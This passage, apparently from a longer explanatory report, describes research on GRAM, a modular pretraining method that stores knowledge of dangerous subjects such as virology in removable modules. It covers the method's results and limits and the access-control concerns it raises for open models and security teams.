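Filtering a model also withholds the removed knowledge from honest users, such as vaccine laboratories. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for such laboratories, but this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

### Removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. The research company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, and Amodei cited it in July as a promising way to make open models safer.

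The method, called GRAM, adds a small module of extra weights for each dangerous subject before training begins. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but often leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of what the model learns about virology is stored in the module. The developer can later delete the module and keep the rest of the model. With four modules, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model, depending on which modules are kept.

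The researchers began with a tiny model trained on children's stories, with modules for topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Finally, they repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The experiments measured what a model knew by comparing how well it and an ordinary model trained on everything predicted the next word in a text. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it predicts only as well as that model did 60 percent of the way through its training. In the stories experiment, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, almost the same as separately filtered models, and far lower on topics it was meant to lose.

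With real scientific texts, deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training. When half of the training documents had no labels, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, because the filtered models learned from unlabeled dangerous documents. This advantage is important because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

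Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge with further training, and GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They call this a limited adversary and expect stronger ones to recover some of the knowledge.

The largest GRAM model was also about 560 times smaller than Kimi K3. The gap between GRAM and an ordinary model on the removed subjects widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues found that larger GRAM models still knew more about those subjects in absolute terms. They have not yet tested how training a GRAM model to follow instructions affects it, and predicting words is not the same as helping someone in a laboratory. Some dangerous skills may also be too closely tied to useful ones for any method to separate. Anthropic's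 *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

If the method works at full scale, a developer could publish a model without its dangerous modules and host the complete version for approved laboratories. AE Studio's newsletter proposes that America build the world's most capable open model this way. It also quotes Fortune's prediction that companies could sell different levels of ability to different customers.

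Under this arrangement, the company would keep every module and decide who else got one, which should worry anyone who shares Jeremy Howard's fear of a gap between what a company can do and what it lets the public do. The arrangement might also hurt security teams. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack, it needed a downloaded model that understood hacking, and a version of GLM-5.2 without that knowledge might have been little help.

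Many safety researchers worry that somebody will find an easy way to restore a deleted skill after a model is published. A developer should therefore also test the model with its dangerous modules in place before publishing it. If that version would be too dangerous to release, the published model's safety depends entirely on a protection that nobody can repair afterwards.
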